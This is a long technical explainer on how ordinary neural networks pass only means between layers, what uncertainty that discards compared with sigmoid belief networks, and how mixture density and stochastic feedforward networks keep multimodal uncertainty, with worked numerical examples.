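# Deterministic and probabilistic neural networks: what is lost when layers pass on only means, and how uncertainty can be kept

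## Background: activations, distributions and kinds of uncertainty

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last list is the prediction. In a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, information moves only from input to output. For a given input, each unit outputs a single number, called its activation, and passes only that number to the next layer.

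The same diagram has a probabilistic reading. A unit can stand for something that may or may not be the case, such as the presence of a wheel in one corner of a picture. Its activation is then the probability, or more generally the mean, of a random quantity. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta, 2018) describes standard networks as propagating only these means, which drops the spread around them. A mean-only pass is a forward pass that replaces every random quantity with its mean before the next layer. How much harm this does depends on which spread it discards, and people use the word "spread" for several different things.

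### What a layer computes

A layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a nonlinear function. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, write layer $l$ as

$$f^{(l)}(u) = \sigma^{(l)}\left(W^{(l)}u + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where $u$ is the list of numbers from the layer below, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ holds the constants (biases), and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Without the nonlinear function a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum.

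Three nonlinear functions matter most here. The logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $-2$ becomes 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so 2 stays 2 and $-2$ becomes 0. Softmax takes a list of numbers $a_i$ and divides each $e^{a_i}$ by the sum of these exponentials. The results are positive and add up to 1, so the list (2, 1, 0) becomes (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Sigmoid and softmax outputs can serve as probabilities. A ReLU output can't, because it has no upper limit, but it can be the mean of a distribution.

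Take a sigmoid unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and $-2$, and bias 1. Its weighted sum is 2 and its activation 0.88. A deterministic unit outputs 0.88 every time it meets this input. A stochastic unit treats 0.88 as a probability and draws: it outputs 1 on about 88% of passes and 0 on the rest. (A sigmoid belief network is a layered model made of such binary stochastic units.)

### The probability needed, in small numbers

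The expectation, or mean, of a random quantity is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. The chapter *Probability and Statistics* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of an investment that returns nothing with probability 0.5, twice the stake with probability 0.4 and ten times the stake with probability 0.1. Its mean return is 1.8 times the stake, which is not one of the possible returns. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 8.36, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.9. An investment that always returns 1.8 times the stake has the same mean but a variance of zero, so knowing only the mean isn't enough to tell the two apart.

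A binary unit that is on with probability $p$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the variance can be computed from the mean. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that a mean-only pass "loses" this variance, but the next layer doesn't use it. If $p = 0.88$, the next layer computes its output as if the unit always took the value 0.88, although in the probabilistic model the unit is always either 0 or 1.

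Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. In the textbook's weather example, it rains on 30% of days, people carry umbrellas on 35%, and both happen on 25%. If the two were independent, both would happen on 10.5% of days, and the covariance is the difference, 0.145. The mean and variance of each quantity don't determine their covariance. Suppose two units are each on half the time. The probability that both are on is 0.5 if they are always in the same state, 0.25 if they are independent, and 0 if they are always in opposite states. A factorised distribution treats its variables as independent, so it keeps each unit's variance correctly but gives 0.25 in all three cases.

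The conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of $y$ when $x$ is known. Given rain, the probability of an umbrella is $0.25/0.30$, about 0.83. The conditional distribution of a hidden quantity given data is called a posterior. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of an HIV test that detects every infection but gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If 0.15% of the population is infected, the posterior probability of infection after one positive result is only 13%, because false alarms outnumber true positives. Infection status is a latent variable here, meaning a quantity in the model that is never observed directly. In a neural network, the hidden quantities are the states of hidden units or the weights.

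The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree. If $q$ is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and $p$ is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), or 0.53 bits. Swapping the two coins gives 0.51 nats, so papers have to state which direction they use.

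Monte Carlo sampling estimates an average by drawing random samples and averaging them. The typical error in estimating a fair coin's chance of heads from $n$ tosses is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.05 for 100 tosses and 0.005 for 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. For a large network, each sample may require a complete forward pass, so this slow fall in error is a large part of why people look for formulas that avoid sampling.

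### Two things called "the spread of the data"

Suppose a stochastic hidden unit has probability 0.2 of being on for half the images in a dataset and probability 0.8 for the other half. Over the whole dataset the unit is on half the time, so its variance is 0.25. That variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(H)}_{0.25} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid x]\big)}_{0.09} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(H \mid x)\big]}_{0.16}.$$

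The 0.09 is how much the unit's mean varies across the images in the dataset. The 0.16 is the spread among the hidden states compatible with a single image.

A deterministic network with the same means outputs 0.2 for half the images and 0.8 for the rest. Because each input gets its own activations, the network reproduces the full 0.09 of variance between images, and in this sense it does not ignore the variance of the data. Batch normalisation even uses this kind of variation. As Duarte and colleagues describe it, the method rescales the values entering a layer by their mean and variance over a batch of training inputs. A mean-only pass does drop the 0.16, which is the variance of the state given the image, and a histogram of activations over the dataset cannot recover it. If the probability were 0.5 for every image, the activations would not vary at all, although the state would be as uncertain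 as a binary state can be. If it were 0 for half the images and 1 for the rest, all of the 0.25 would be variation between images and the mean-only pass would lose nothing.

The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same formulas can handle both. Shekhovtsov and colleagues use one set of rules for passing means and variances through layers in both cases, but a good result in one case doesn't show that the rules work in the other. In some experiments they estimate each layer's statistics over a whole dataset of handwritten digits, in order to normalise the network. In others they hold a single image fixed and estimate how the units are distributed given that image, when noise perturbs the image or the units themselves are random.

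The same distinction applies to a network's answers. Duarte and colleagues note that when a network is trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, the best possible predictor is the conditional mean of $y$ given $x$, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the right answer to some input is $-1$ half the time and $+1$ half the time, the ideal network outputs 0, which is never right. Its predictions still vary from input to input, as they should.

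Keeping only the mean is not always a defect. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) measure uncertainty by the loss someone should expect after making the best decision they can. If the decision is to guess a single number under squared error, the best guess is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. Someone who needs only that guess loses nothing by receiving the mean alone. The variance matters when they also want to know how wrong the guess may be, or when the guess will go through another nonlinear step.

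### Where spread inside a network comes from

Noisy or missing inputs are the most familiar source of uncertainty. The noise level of a laser range-finder is often known in advance, and a depth camera may return no value at all for some points. Shekhovtsov and colleagues added many samples of random noise to one image and passed each noisy copy through a small trained image classifier. The average of the outputs differed from the output for the clean image.

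Random hidden units make a network's activations vary even when the input is known exactly. Two passes with the same image and weights can give different hidden states, and so different outputs. Some models include random units by design. Dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, adds similar noise to an otherwise ordinary network.

The remaining source of uncertainty is the weights, because a finite training set rarely singles out one setting of them. Neural networks usually keep one value per weight, whereas a Bayesian neural network keeps a posterior distribution over the weights (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020, *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*). To predict, one repeatedly draws a set of weights from the posterior and runs the network with them. Wide disagreement among the outputs means high uncertainty.

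For a unit with independent Gaussian weights, *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the weighted sum as the sum of each weight's variance times its squared input, plus the variance of the bias. If a unit has no bias and one weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, an input of exactly 3 gives a sum with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. An input of exactly 10 gives mean 20 and standard deviation 5.

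A method built for one source of uncertainty may not respond to another. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) includes a toy regression test that increases the input noise and records the spread of the output. The spread barely changed with Flipout, which samples the weights, and changed most with ensembles, which are several networks trained separately. Although the test is a toy, it is reason enough not to assume that a Bayesian network will account for the noise from a bad sensor.

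### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty in a prediction can also be classified by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. The terms come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains. If a coin lands heads 56 times in 100 tosses, doubt about whether it is fair is epistemic, and more tosses will reduce it. The next toss would still be random even if we knew the coin's bias exactly, and that remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

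In a Bayesian network both enter a single formula, which averages the prediction over the posterior on the weights $\theta$ given training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Jospin and colleagues identify the aleatoric part with $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, the spread of answers under one setting of the weights, and the epistemic part with $p(\theta \mid D)$. Different mixes of the two can give the same averaged prediction. Suppose two settings of the weights are equally plausible. If both give an event probability 0.5, the average is 0.5 and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but most of the uncertainty is epistemic, because it is about which setting is right.

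These uncertainties are usually measured with entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the outcomes. Total entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies within the two settings, which is 0.69 nats when both settings give 0.5 and 0.33 nats when they give 0.9 and 0.1. The epistemic part is the remainder, 0 and 0.37 nats respectively.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss looks aleatoric until someone measures the coin's motion closely enough to predict how it will land. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that measuring more features of each example can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible.

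More data do not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although many authors define it as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample with two regions of inputs. All training data come from the first region, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is fixed but unknown. Uncertainty about a label in the second region is therefore entirely epistemic, yet a million more training examples from the first region would leave it at exactly one bit, while a single observation from the second would remove it. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the broader criticism that researchers use each of the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities. Defining the terms by where the uncertainty comes from, and treating reducibility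 as a separate question about which data one can collect, avoids at least Young's contradiction.

### Deterministic layers can still output a distribution

A discriminative model describes $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given an input such as an image. A generative model describes $p(x)$, the probability of the data themselves, or the joint distribution of data and labels, and can produce new examples. The distinction between discriminative and generative models is separate from the one between deterministic and probabilistic models.

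An ordinary image classifier has only deterministic layers, and its softmax output is a probability distribution over labels. With a suitable loss, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training drives that output towards the true $p(y \mid x)$, so the classifier can express aleatoric uncertainty about the label without stochastic units. A regression network can likewise output a variance alongside its mean. Real classifiers are often overconfident, as Duarte and colleagues warn, and the agreement between their stated confidence and how often they are right is called calibration. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for epistemic uncertainty, which a model can represent either in its outputs, with fixed weights, or in the weights themselves. An ordinary classifier still does not represent alternative hidden states or alternative weights for a given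 input.

Generative models can have deterministic layers too. A normalising flow draws random numbers from a simple distribution and passes them through a deterministic, invertible network to produce data. An autoregressive model, the type behind most language models, predicts each piece of the data from the pieces before it. It needs no explicit latent variables, as Chen (2025) notes in *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI*.

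Chen's simplest comparison concerns principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for compressing data with a linear map. Ordinary PCA is deterministic and assigns no probabilities. Probabilistic PCA keeps a linear map but adds a random latent variable and random noise, which makes it a generative model. Randomness can enter a network at the input, in the hidden layers, in the weights or only at the output, and one network may combine these options. For example, Thompson and colleagues train networks in which a deterministic layer feeds a Bayesian one. Formally, a deterministic layer is a conditional distribution that puts all its probability on a single value. Shekhovtsov and colleagues use this fact to describe ordinary networks and networks of random units with the same model.

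## How a feed-forward network replaces random states with their means

An ordinary sigmoid network has a counterpart with the same connections and weights whose hidden units output 0 or 1 at random. Comparing the two shows what a network computes when its layers pass on only means, and how far its outputs can be from the probabilities they resemble.

### The sigmoid belief network

The random counterpart comes from Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*. A sigmoid belief network is an ordered set of binary units. Unit $i$ looks at the states $s_j$ of the units before it and switches on with probability

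$$P(S_i = 1 \mid s_j,\ j<i) = S\Big(\sum_{j<i} w_{ij}s_j\Big),$$

where $S$ is the logistic sigmoid. A bias enters as the weight from an extra unit that is always on. Multiplying these conditional probabilities over all units gives the probability of a complete state of the network. In the layered version, a unit's inputs are the units of the layer below.

Neal wanted the sigmoid belief network to learn arbitrary distributions over binary patterns faster than the older Boltzmann machine, a network of binary random units with symmetric connections. *Deep belief networks are exact* (2026) proves that a finite sigmoid belief network can represent exactly any distribution that gives every binary pattern a positive probability. The construction uses up to 3,070 layers for ten-bit patterns, and the proof doesn't provide a way to find the weights.

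Running the network forward is easy. Fix the inputs, draw a 0 or 1 for each unit in the first hidden layer, use those draws to compute the probabilities for the second layer, draw again, and continue to the output. Each pass gives an independent sample from the exact distribution of the outputs given the input. (This works because the known units come first. Inferring hidden states from observed outputs is much harder.)

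### The exact probability is a sum over all hidden states

Sampling gives draws, whereas an ordinary network gives a number. To get the exact probability that a unit $Y$ in the second hidden layer is on, one has to average over everything the first hidden layer might do. If that layer has $n$ units with joint state $h$, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \sum_{h \in \{0,1\}^n} P(h \mid x)\, S(w \cdot h + b) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(w \cdot H + b) \mid x\big].$$

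The sum has 4 terms for two units, 1,024 for ten and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

The first hidden layer needs no such sum because its inputs are known. The activation of an ordinary sigmoid unit there is exactly the probability that the random unit is on. For the same reason, Neal describes the deterministic and random networks as essentially equivalent when they have no hidden units. With hidden units, the two start to differ at the layer after the first hidden layer.

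Once the input is known, units in the first hidden layer are independent, but units in the second and later layers are correlated because they share random parents. When a parent is on, all the units it excites are more likely to be on. The distribution over states of the second layer is therefore not a product of separate probabilities, and the exact calculation for the third layer has to take the correlations into account.

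### From the sum to the ordinary forward pass

Three steps turn this sum into the formula for an ordinary network. The first is to treat the units of the layer below as independent, each with its own mean $\mu_j$. Since the mean of a binary unit fixes its distribution, the $n$ means now describe the distribution of the whole layer. But the average still has $2^n$ terms, because $S$ is nonlinear.

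The second step moves the average inside the nonlinear function:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(w \cdot H + b)\big] \approx S\big(\mathbb{E}[w \cdot H + b]\big).$$

The third step is exact. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, so

$$\mu_Y = S(w \cdot \mu + b).$$

With $\mu$ as the list of activations, this is the ordinary sigmoid layer. Repeating it layer by layer gives the standard forward pass.

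Shekhovtsov and colleagues state both the independence assumption and the substitution when they derive this result. The final formula needs only the substitution, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means even when the units are correlated. Correlations between units affect how far the mean-only pass's result is from the exact probability, but not the result it computes from given means.

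### The size of the error

Write $A = w \cdot H + b$ for the random weighted sum and $\bar a$ for its mean. A Taylor expansion of $S$ around $\bar a$ gives

$$S(A) = S(\bar a) + S'(\bar a)(A - \bar a) + \tfrac{1}{2}S''(\bar a)(A-\bar a)^2 + \dots$$

Averaging removes the linear term, since $A - \bar a$ is zero on average, and turns the squared term into a variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(A)] - S(\bar a) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, S''(\bar a)\, \mathrm{Var}(A).$$

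The leading error term is half the function's curvature times the variance of the weighted sum. This term and all higher terms are zero if the function is affine (a straight line) or the weighted sum has no variance. Errors can also cancel by accident, as they do for a sigmoid unit whose weighted sum is distributed symmetrically around zero.

The sigmoid's curvature is positive where its output is below 0.5 and negative where it is above, so to second order, the mean-only pass gives probabilities that are too far from 0.5.

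*Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (Mishra, 2026) bounds the gap between a function's mean output and its output at the mean input. If the function's second derivative always lies between $m$ and $M$, the gap lies between $\tfrac{m}{2}$ and $\tfrac{M}{2}$ times the input's variance. The sigmoid's second derivative stays within about $\pm 0.096$, so the error from passing on only the mean is at most about 0.048 times the variance of the weighted sum. This keeps the error below 0.005 when the variance is 0.1, but at a variance of 10 the bound is about 0.48, which is nearly useless for a probability. Mishra also bounds the error that remains after the second-order term is included, by a quantity proportional to the average cubed distance from the mean. Halving every deviation divides the second-order term by 4 and this bound by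 8, so the second-order formula is reliable for small spreads but can fail for large ones.

The spread is usually large because the weights are large. If the units are independent, the variance of the weighted sum is $\sum_j w_j^2\mu_j(1-\mu_j)$, which grows with the square of the weights. In *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks*, Shen and Cremers (2020) call the approximation coarse, and accurate only for small weights or where the function is already close to linear. They conjecture that this may be part of why weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and ReLU units work well. With ReLU, the error arises only when the possible sums fall on both sides of the kink at 0. If the weighted sum is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the ReLU of the mean is 3, and so is the mean of the ReLU. If the sum is equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$, the mean-only output is 0 but the true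 average is 0.5.

The same linear approximation can also pass on a variance. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) describes how the method uses the network's output at the mean input as the output mean and computes the output covariance from the network's gradient. The method becomes exact as the input variance approaches zero.

### A worked case: the AND gate

Shekhovtsov and colleagues illustrate the error with a unit that should be on only when two binary inputs are both on. They ask for a probability of at least 0.95 when both inputs are on and at most 0.05 when only one is. For a unit of the form $S(a(x_1+x_2)+b)$ this means

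$$2a + b = \ln 19, \qquad a + b = -\ln 19,$$

so $a = 2\ln 19 \approx 5.89$ and $b = -3\ln 19 \approx -8.83$. The unit is easier to read as $S(5.89(x_1+x_2-1.5))$. The paper prints $b = -1.5$, which fits its own results only if the constant stands inside the bracket, as it does here. Added outside, it would give a probability of 0.99 with only one input on.

Now let each input be on with probability 0.5, independently. The four joint states are equally likely, and the exact probability is

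$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[S(-8.83) + 2\,S(-2.94) + S(2.94)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\big[0.00 + 0.10 + 0.95\big] \approx 0.26.$$

The mean-only pass sets both inputs to 0.5 and outputs $S(5.89(1-1.5)) = S(-2.94) = 0.05$. It gives the same output when one input is certainly off and the other certainly on, because the inputs sum to 1 in both cases.

| Probabilities of the two inputs | Mean-only output | Exact output of the unit | Both on, if independent |
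|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The random unit is a good AND gate in every row. The mean-only version agrees with it when the inputs are certain, but its output is much too low when they are uncertain. In the paper's motivating example, a detector reports a car wheel with probability 0.5 and a car roof with probability 0.3. The exact output for "both present" is then 0.17, and the mean-only output is 0.016, about a tenth of that. For an OR gate, the mean-only output is too high. With the same tolerances and two inputs at 0.5, the exact output is 0.74 and the mean-only output is 0.95.

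The second-order formula gives the correct sign of the error but not its size. For two inputs at 0.5, the weighted sum has variance 17.3 and the formula predicts an error of 0.37, but the actual error is 0.21. In the last row of the table, the curvature at the mean is zero, so the formula predicts no error, but the mean-only output is too low by 0.05 because the distribution of the sum is skewed.

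The mean-only approximation is worst for units that make sharp logical decisions. Dividing the AND gate's weights and bias by ten makes the approximation close. For two inputs at 0.5, the exact output is 0.430 and the mean-only output is 0.427. But the unit no longer works as an AND gate, because its output is 0.29 with both inputs off and only 0.57 with both on.

Correlation between the inputs matters just as much. With the original gate and both means still at 0.5, the exact output rises to 0.48 if the two inputs are always in the same state and falls to 0.05 if they are always in opposite states. The mean-only pass gives 0.05 in all these cases, while a factorised distribution would give 0.26. The mean-only pass is exactly right for opposite states because the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is then always 1, even though each input is as uncertain as it can be.

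### Why people use the shortcut anyway

A mean-only pass between two layers of a hundred units takes 10,000 multiplications, which a computer performs as one matrix multiplication, while the exact average requires summing $10^{30}$ terms. Sampling takes about as much computation per pass as the mean-only method, but each pass gives only one draw, and an accurate average needs many.

Passing on only means also makes a network easier to train. The output is then a smooth function of the weights (apart from kinks such as ReLU's), so backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight affects the loss, gives exact gradients. Drawing a 0 or a 1 interrupts that calculation because, as Shen and Cremers point out, it isn't differentiable. Neal himself advised in 1992 that deterministic networks would probably remain the best choice for problems that don't need the special abilities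 of random ones, because exact gradients generally allow faster learning.

*A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Schlesinger, 2017) describes a choice between two compromises. Ordinary training replaces the random model with an approximate one and follows its exact gradient. Schlesinger's algorithm keeps the random model but follows an approximate gradient, drawing random states in the forward pass and then sending errors backward as in ordinary backpropagation.

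On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using random states reduced overfitting in a sigmoid network: test accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.6%, while training accuracy fell from 85.1% to 79.5%. To make ReLU units random, Schlesinger had to replace each one with a sum of sigmoids. The random version of the resulting network reached 72.6% test accuracy, against 71.5% for the deterministic version, but the original deterministic ReLU network was the most accurate, at 74.3%.

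Shen and Cremers tried a mixture in which, on each training pass, a random selection of units draws random states and the rest pass on their means. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, drawing states for 30% of units worked best of the fractions they tried. In a recurrent network that reads scrambled images of digits pixel by pixel, the mixture raised accuracy from 90.5% to 91.5%, while dropout reached 92.0%. These results look more like the effect of regularisation than of more faithful probabilities, since noise during training often reduces overfitting by itself.

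### Other probabilistic readings of the same network

Schlesinger proposes reading an activation as an expectation rather than a probability, so that units with negative or unbounded outputs can also have a random counterpart, as sigmoid units do. Under this reading, the output of a tanh unit is the mean of a random variable that takes only the values $-1$ and $1$.

Shen and Cremers extend this to most standard architectures by treating a network as a chain graph, a probabilistic model that can combine directed and undirected links. Each layer is a group of random variables that are independent given the layers feeding into it. The forward pass again follows from a linear approximation, and the type of variable determines the activation function. Binary variables give sigmoid or tanh, and variables with several categories give softmax. Gaussian variables with negative values set to zero closely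 approximate ReLU, provided their spread depends on the weighted sum in a particular way.

Mean-field theory in physics uses a similar calculation. An Ising model is a collection of interacting spins that each point up or down, and the simplest mean-field approximation replaces a spin's neighbours with their averages. The equation for each spin's average then has the form of a tanh unit. *Correspondence Between Ising Machines and Neural Networks* (2025) uses such equations for a shallow network. It scales the connections down because the equations can have more than one solution when the connections are strong or the temperature is low.

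Schlesinger observes that even a fully deterministic function has a probabilistic reading, since its output is trivially its own mean. We therefore learn little about a network from the fact that it has such a reading. The important questions are whether the random variables in it correspond to anything and whether their means are enough.

For some models, means are enough. *Neural Networks Processing Mean Values of Random Variables* (Barber, Clark and Anderson) starts from the idea that low-level sensory processing and motor control may need only the means of quantities, not their full distributions. A later version, *Designing neural networks that process mean values of random variables* (Barber and Clark, 2010), computes a network's weights directly from a given probabilistic model, without training. A group of twenty sigmoid neurons encodes each variable's mean, and the network updates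 these values repeatedly instead of in a single forward pass.

In a test with five variables, the decoded means matched direct calculation to within 0.0002. Given contradictory values of $-0.25$ and $0.5$ for two copies of one quantity, the network settled on their average, 0.125. This works because Barber and Clark assume that the variables are Gaussian and depend on each other linearly, even though the individual neurons are nonlinear. With linear relations, the error term is zero, and the variance of a variable has no effect on the means of the others.

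### Whether a trained network approximates anything

The main objection to this analysis is that nobody trains an ordinary classifier to approximate a belief network. Training computes the loss from the mean-only outputs and adjusts the weights to improve those outputs. The belief network with the same weights is a different model, so a disagreement between the two isn't an error in the classifier.

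In *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023) agree that the forward pass treats each unit's expectation as its actual value, and that the result differs from exact inference in the corresponding belief network. They then construct another probabilistic model in which exact inference matches the forward pass. First, wherever a hidden unit feeds several others, they give each of those its own copy of the unit and of everything below it. Then they replace every hidden unit with $L$ such copies and divide the outgoing weights by $L$. The copies draw their states independently, so their average approaches the mean as $L$ grows.

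In the AND gate, using 100 independent copies of each input reduces the variance of the weighted sum from 17.3 to 0.17. The exact output for two inputs at 0.5 falls from 0.26 to about 0.054, almost the mean-only value. Li and colleagues prove for sigmoid networks that, as the number of copies goes to infinity, the forward pass gives exact probabilities and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is the exact gradient of the model's log-likelihood. That gradient is wrong for the ordinary belief network with the same weights. By this standard, training is better described as optimising the infinite model than the ordinary one.

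Under this reading, however, a hidden unit no longer stands for one thing that is either present or absent. An activation of 0.5 in a "wheel" unit means that half of infinitely many copies of the unit are on, not that there is an even chance that the picture contains a wheel.

The objection holds for a classifier that people judge only by its outputs. It doesn't hold if someone reads hidden activations as the probabilities that parts are present, the interpretation Shekhovtsov and colleagues criticise. Retraining can't fix a single AND unit either. Whatever its weights, its weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between its sums at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so if it outputs at most 0.05 for both of those inputs, it must also output at most 0.05 at (0.5, 0.5). A network with more hidden units could learn to output 0.25 there, given training examples with uncertain inputs, but this would build in the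 assumption that the inputs are independent.

The loss is also real when noise is physically present, such as when dropout switches off units during training or a noisy sensor perturbs the inputs. In both cases, repeated runs can estimate the average output over the noise, and Shekhovtsov and colleagues find measurable gaps between this average and the mean-only output, layer by layer. The infinite model does not justify passing on only means here, because a sensor gives one noisy reading rather than the average of infinitely many independent ones.

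## What deterministic hidden units can and cannot express

For the AND gate, the mean-only pass gave the wrong mean. Even a correct mean can be useless when one input has several correct answers. Such one-to-many problems include predicting a person's possible facial expressions from an average picture of them and predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half.

### One input, several right answers

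Take again the input whose right answer is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. A network that outputs $f$ for it has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f+1)^2 = f^2 + 1.$$

The minimum is at $f = 0$, a value the target never takes, and more data or more hidden units won't change that. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) proves more generally that the expected error splits into the squared distance between the output and the conditional mean, which training can reduce to zero, and the variance of the target, which no choice of weights affects. Bishop's practical example is a robot arm that can reach the same point in two postures. Averaging the two sets of joint angles gives a third posture, which generally does not reach that point.

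Training with squared error amounts to assuming that answers follow a Gaussian of fixed width centered on the network's output. Here the best such Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, so its density is highest at 0, where there are no data. Its average log-density on the data is $-1.42$ nats.

One binary stochastic unit can reproduce both answers. Let $h$ be on with probability 0.5, and let the output be $2h - 1$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05. Each pass gives a value near $-1$ or $+1$, and the average log-density rises to 1.38 nats. (A density can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive.) If we replace $h$ with its mean, the output is 0 again. The output is linear in $h$, so the approximation error from the previous section is zero, but the network no longer produces either answer.

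Deterministic hidden units have a further limitation when outputs depend on each other. Suppose two pixels are either both on or both off, with equal chance. The best a deterministic network with one sigmoid output per pixel can do is predict 0.5 for each, which gives each of the four patterns probability 0.25. A stochastic hidden unit that feeds both pixels can make them agree. Montúfar (2015), in *Universal Approximation of Markov Kernels by Shallow Stochastic Feedforward Networks*, points out that a network can compute a deterministic function one output at a time, using separate groups of units, but that this doesn't work for random outputs that depend on each other.

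### Changing only the output layer

Bishop's remedy keeps the hidden layers deterministic and changes what the outputs stand for. In a mixture density network, they are the parameters of a weighted sum of $m$ Gaussians:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\, \mathcal{N}\big(y;\ \mu_i(x),\ \sigma_i(x)^2\big).$$

A softmax produces the weights $\alpha_i$, an exponential keeps the widths $\sigma_i$ positive, and the network outputs the centres $\mu_i$ directly. For a target with $c$ dimensions, this takes $(c+2)m$ outputs. The $\pm 1$ example needs six outputs: two weights of 0.5, centres at $-1$ and $+1$, and two small widths. Ordinary backpropagation can train the network, because the log-density is a smooth function of these outputs.

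With enough Gaussians and hidden units, a mixture density network can approximate any conditional density as closely as desired. On the robot arm, one with two Gaussians and 10 hidden units had a root-mean-square position error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0578 for a least-squares network with 20 hidden units.

Classifiers don't have this problem, because the mean of a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere is the full list of class probabilities. Dividing the range of a continuous target into bins and applying a softmax over them also lets a network predict a distribution with several peaks, without using Gaussians.

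The output layer can become very large when many outputs vary together. A softmax over all joint patterns of $s$ binary outputs needs $2^s$ entries. A network can avoid this by drawing the outputs one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones, as language models do with tokens. In a mixture density network for images of 48 by 48 pixels, each additional Gaussian adds 2,306 outputs, and the designer must fix the number of Gaussians in advance. An image with ten independent two-way choices has 1,024 distinct versions, and the mixture needs a Gaussian for each.

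### How N random units can give 2^N modes

A layer of $N$ binary stochastic units has $2^N$ joint states, and each state $h$ leads to its own output centre, $Wh + b$. With Gaussian noise around each centre, the output distribution is a mixture of $2^N$ Gaussians, which can have a separate mode, or peak, near each centre. For example, three units with output weights 1, 2 and 4 and no bias give centres at each integer from 0 to 7. Ten units are enough for the 1,024 versions of the image, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

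$2^N$ is an upper limit. Three units with equal weights give only four distinct centres, because each centre depends only on how many units are on. Even with unequal weights, the eight centres can't be set independently, because three weights and a bias determine them all. Their probabilities are also constrained. Units that are independent given the input have one probability each, and no choice of these gives a probability of 0.5 to "all on" and 0.5 to "all off". The units would need a shared random parent in the layer below to produce that distribution. Tang and Salakhutdinov (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, acknowledge that a large network will have far fewer than $2^N$ modes in practice, because the components share weights.

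### A hybrid of stochastic and deterministic units

Tang and Salakhutdinov put deterministic and stochastic units in the same layer. If all hidden units are binary and stochastic, changing $x$ changes the probabilities of the output centres but not their positions. Fitting data that lie along two smooth curves would then require many centres, or enough noise to fill the gaps between centres. In the hybrid layer, deterministic units can move each centre smoothly with $x$, while the stochastic units determine which curve it lies on.

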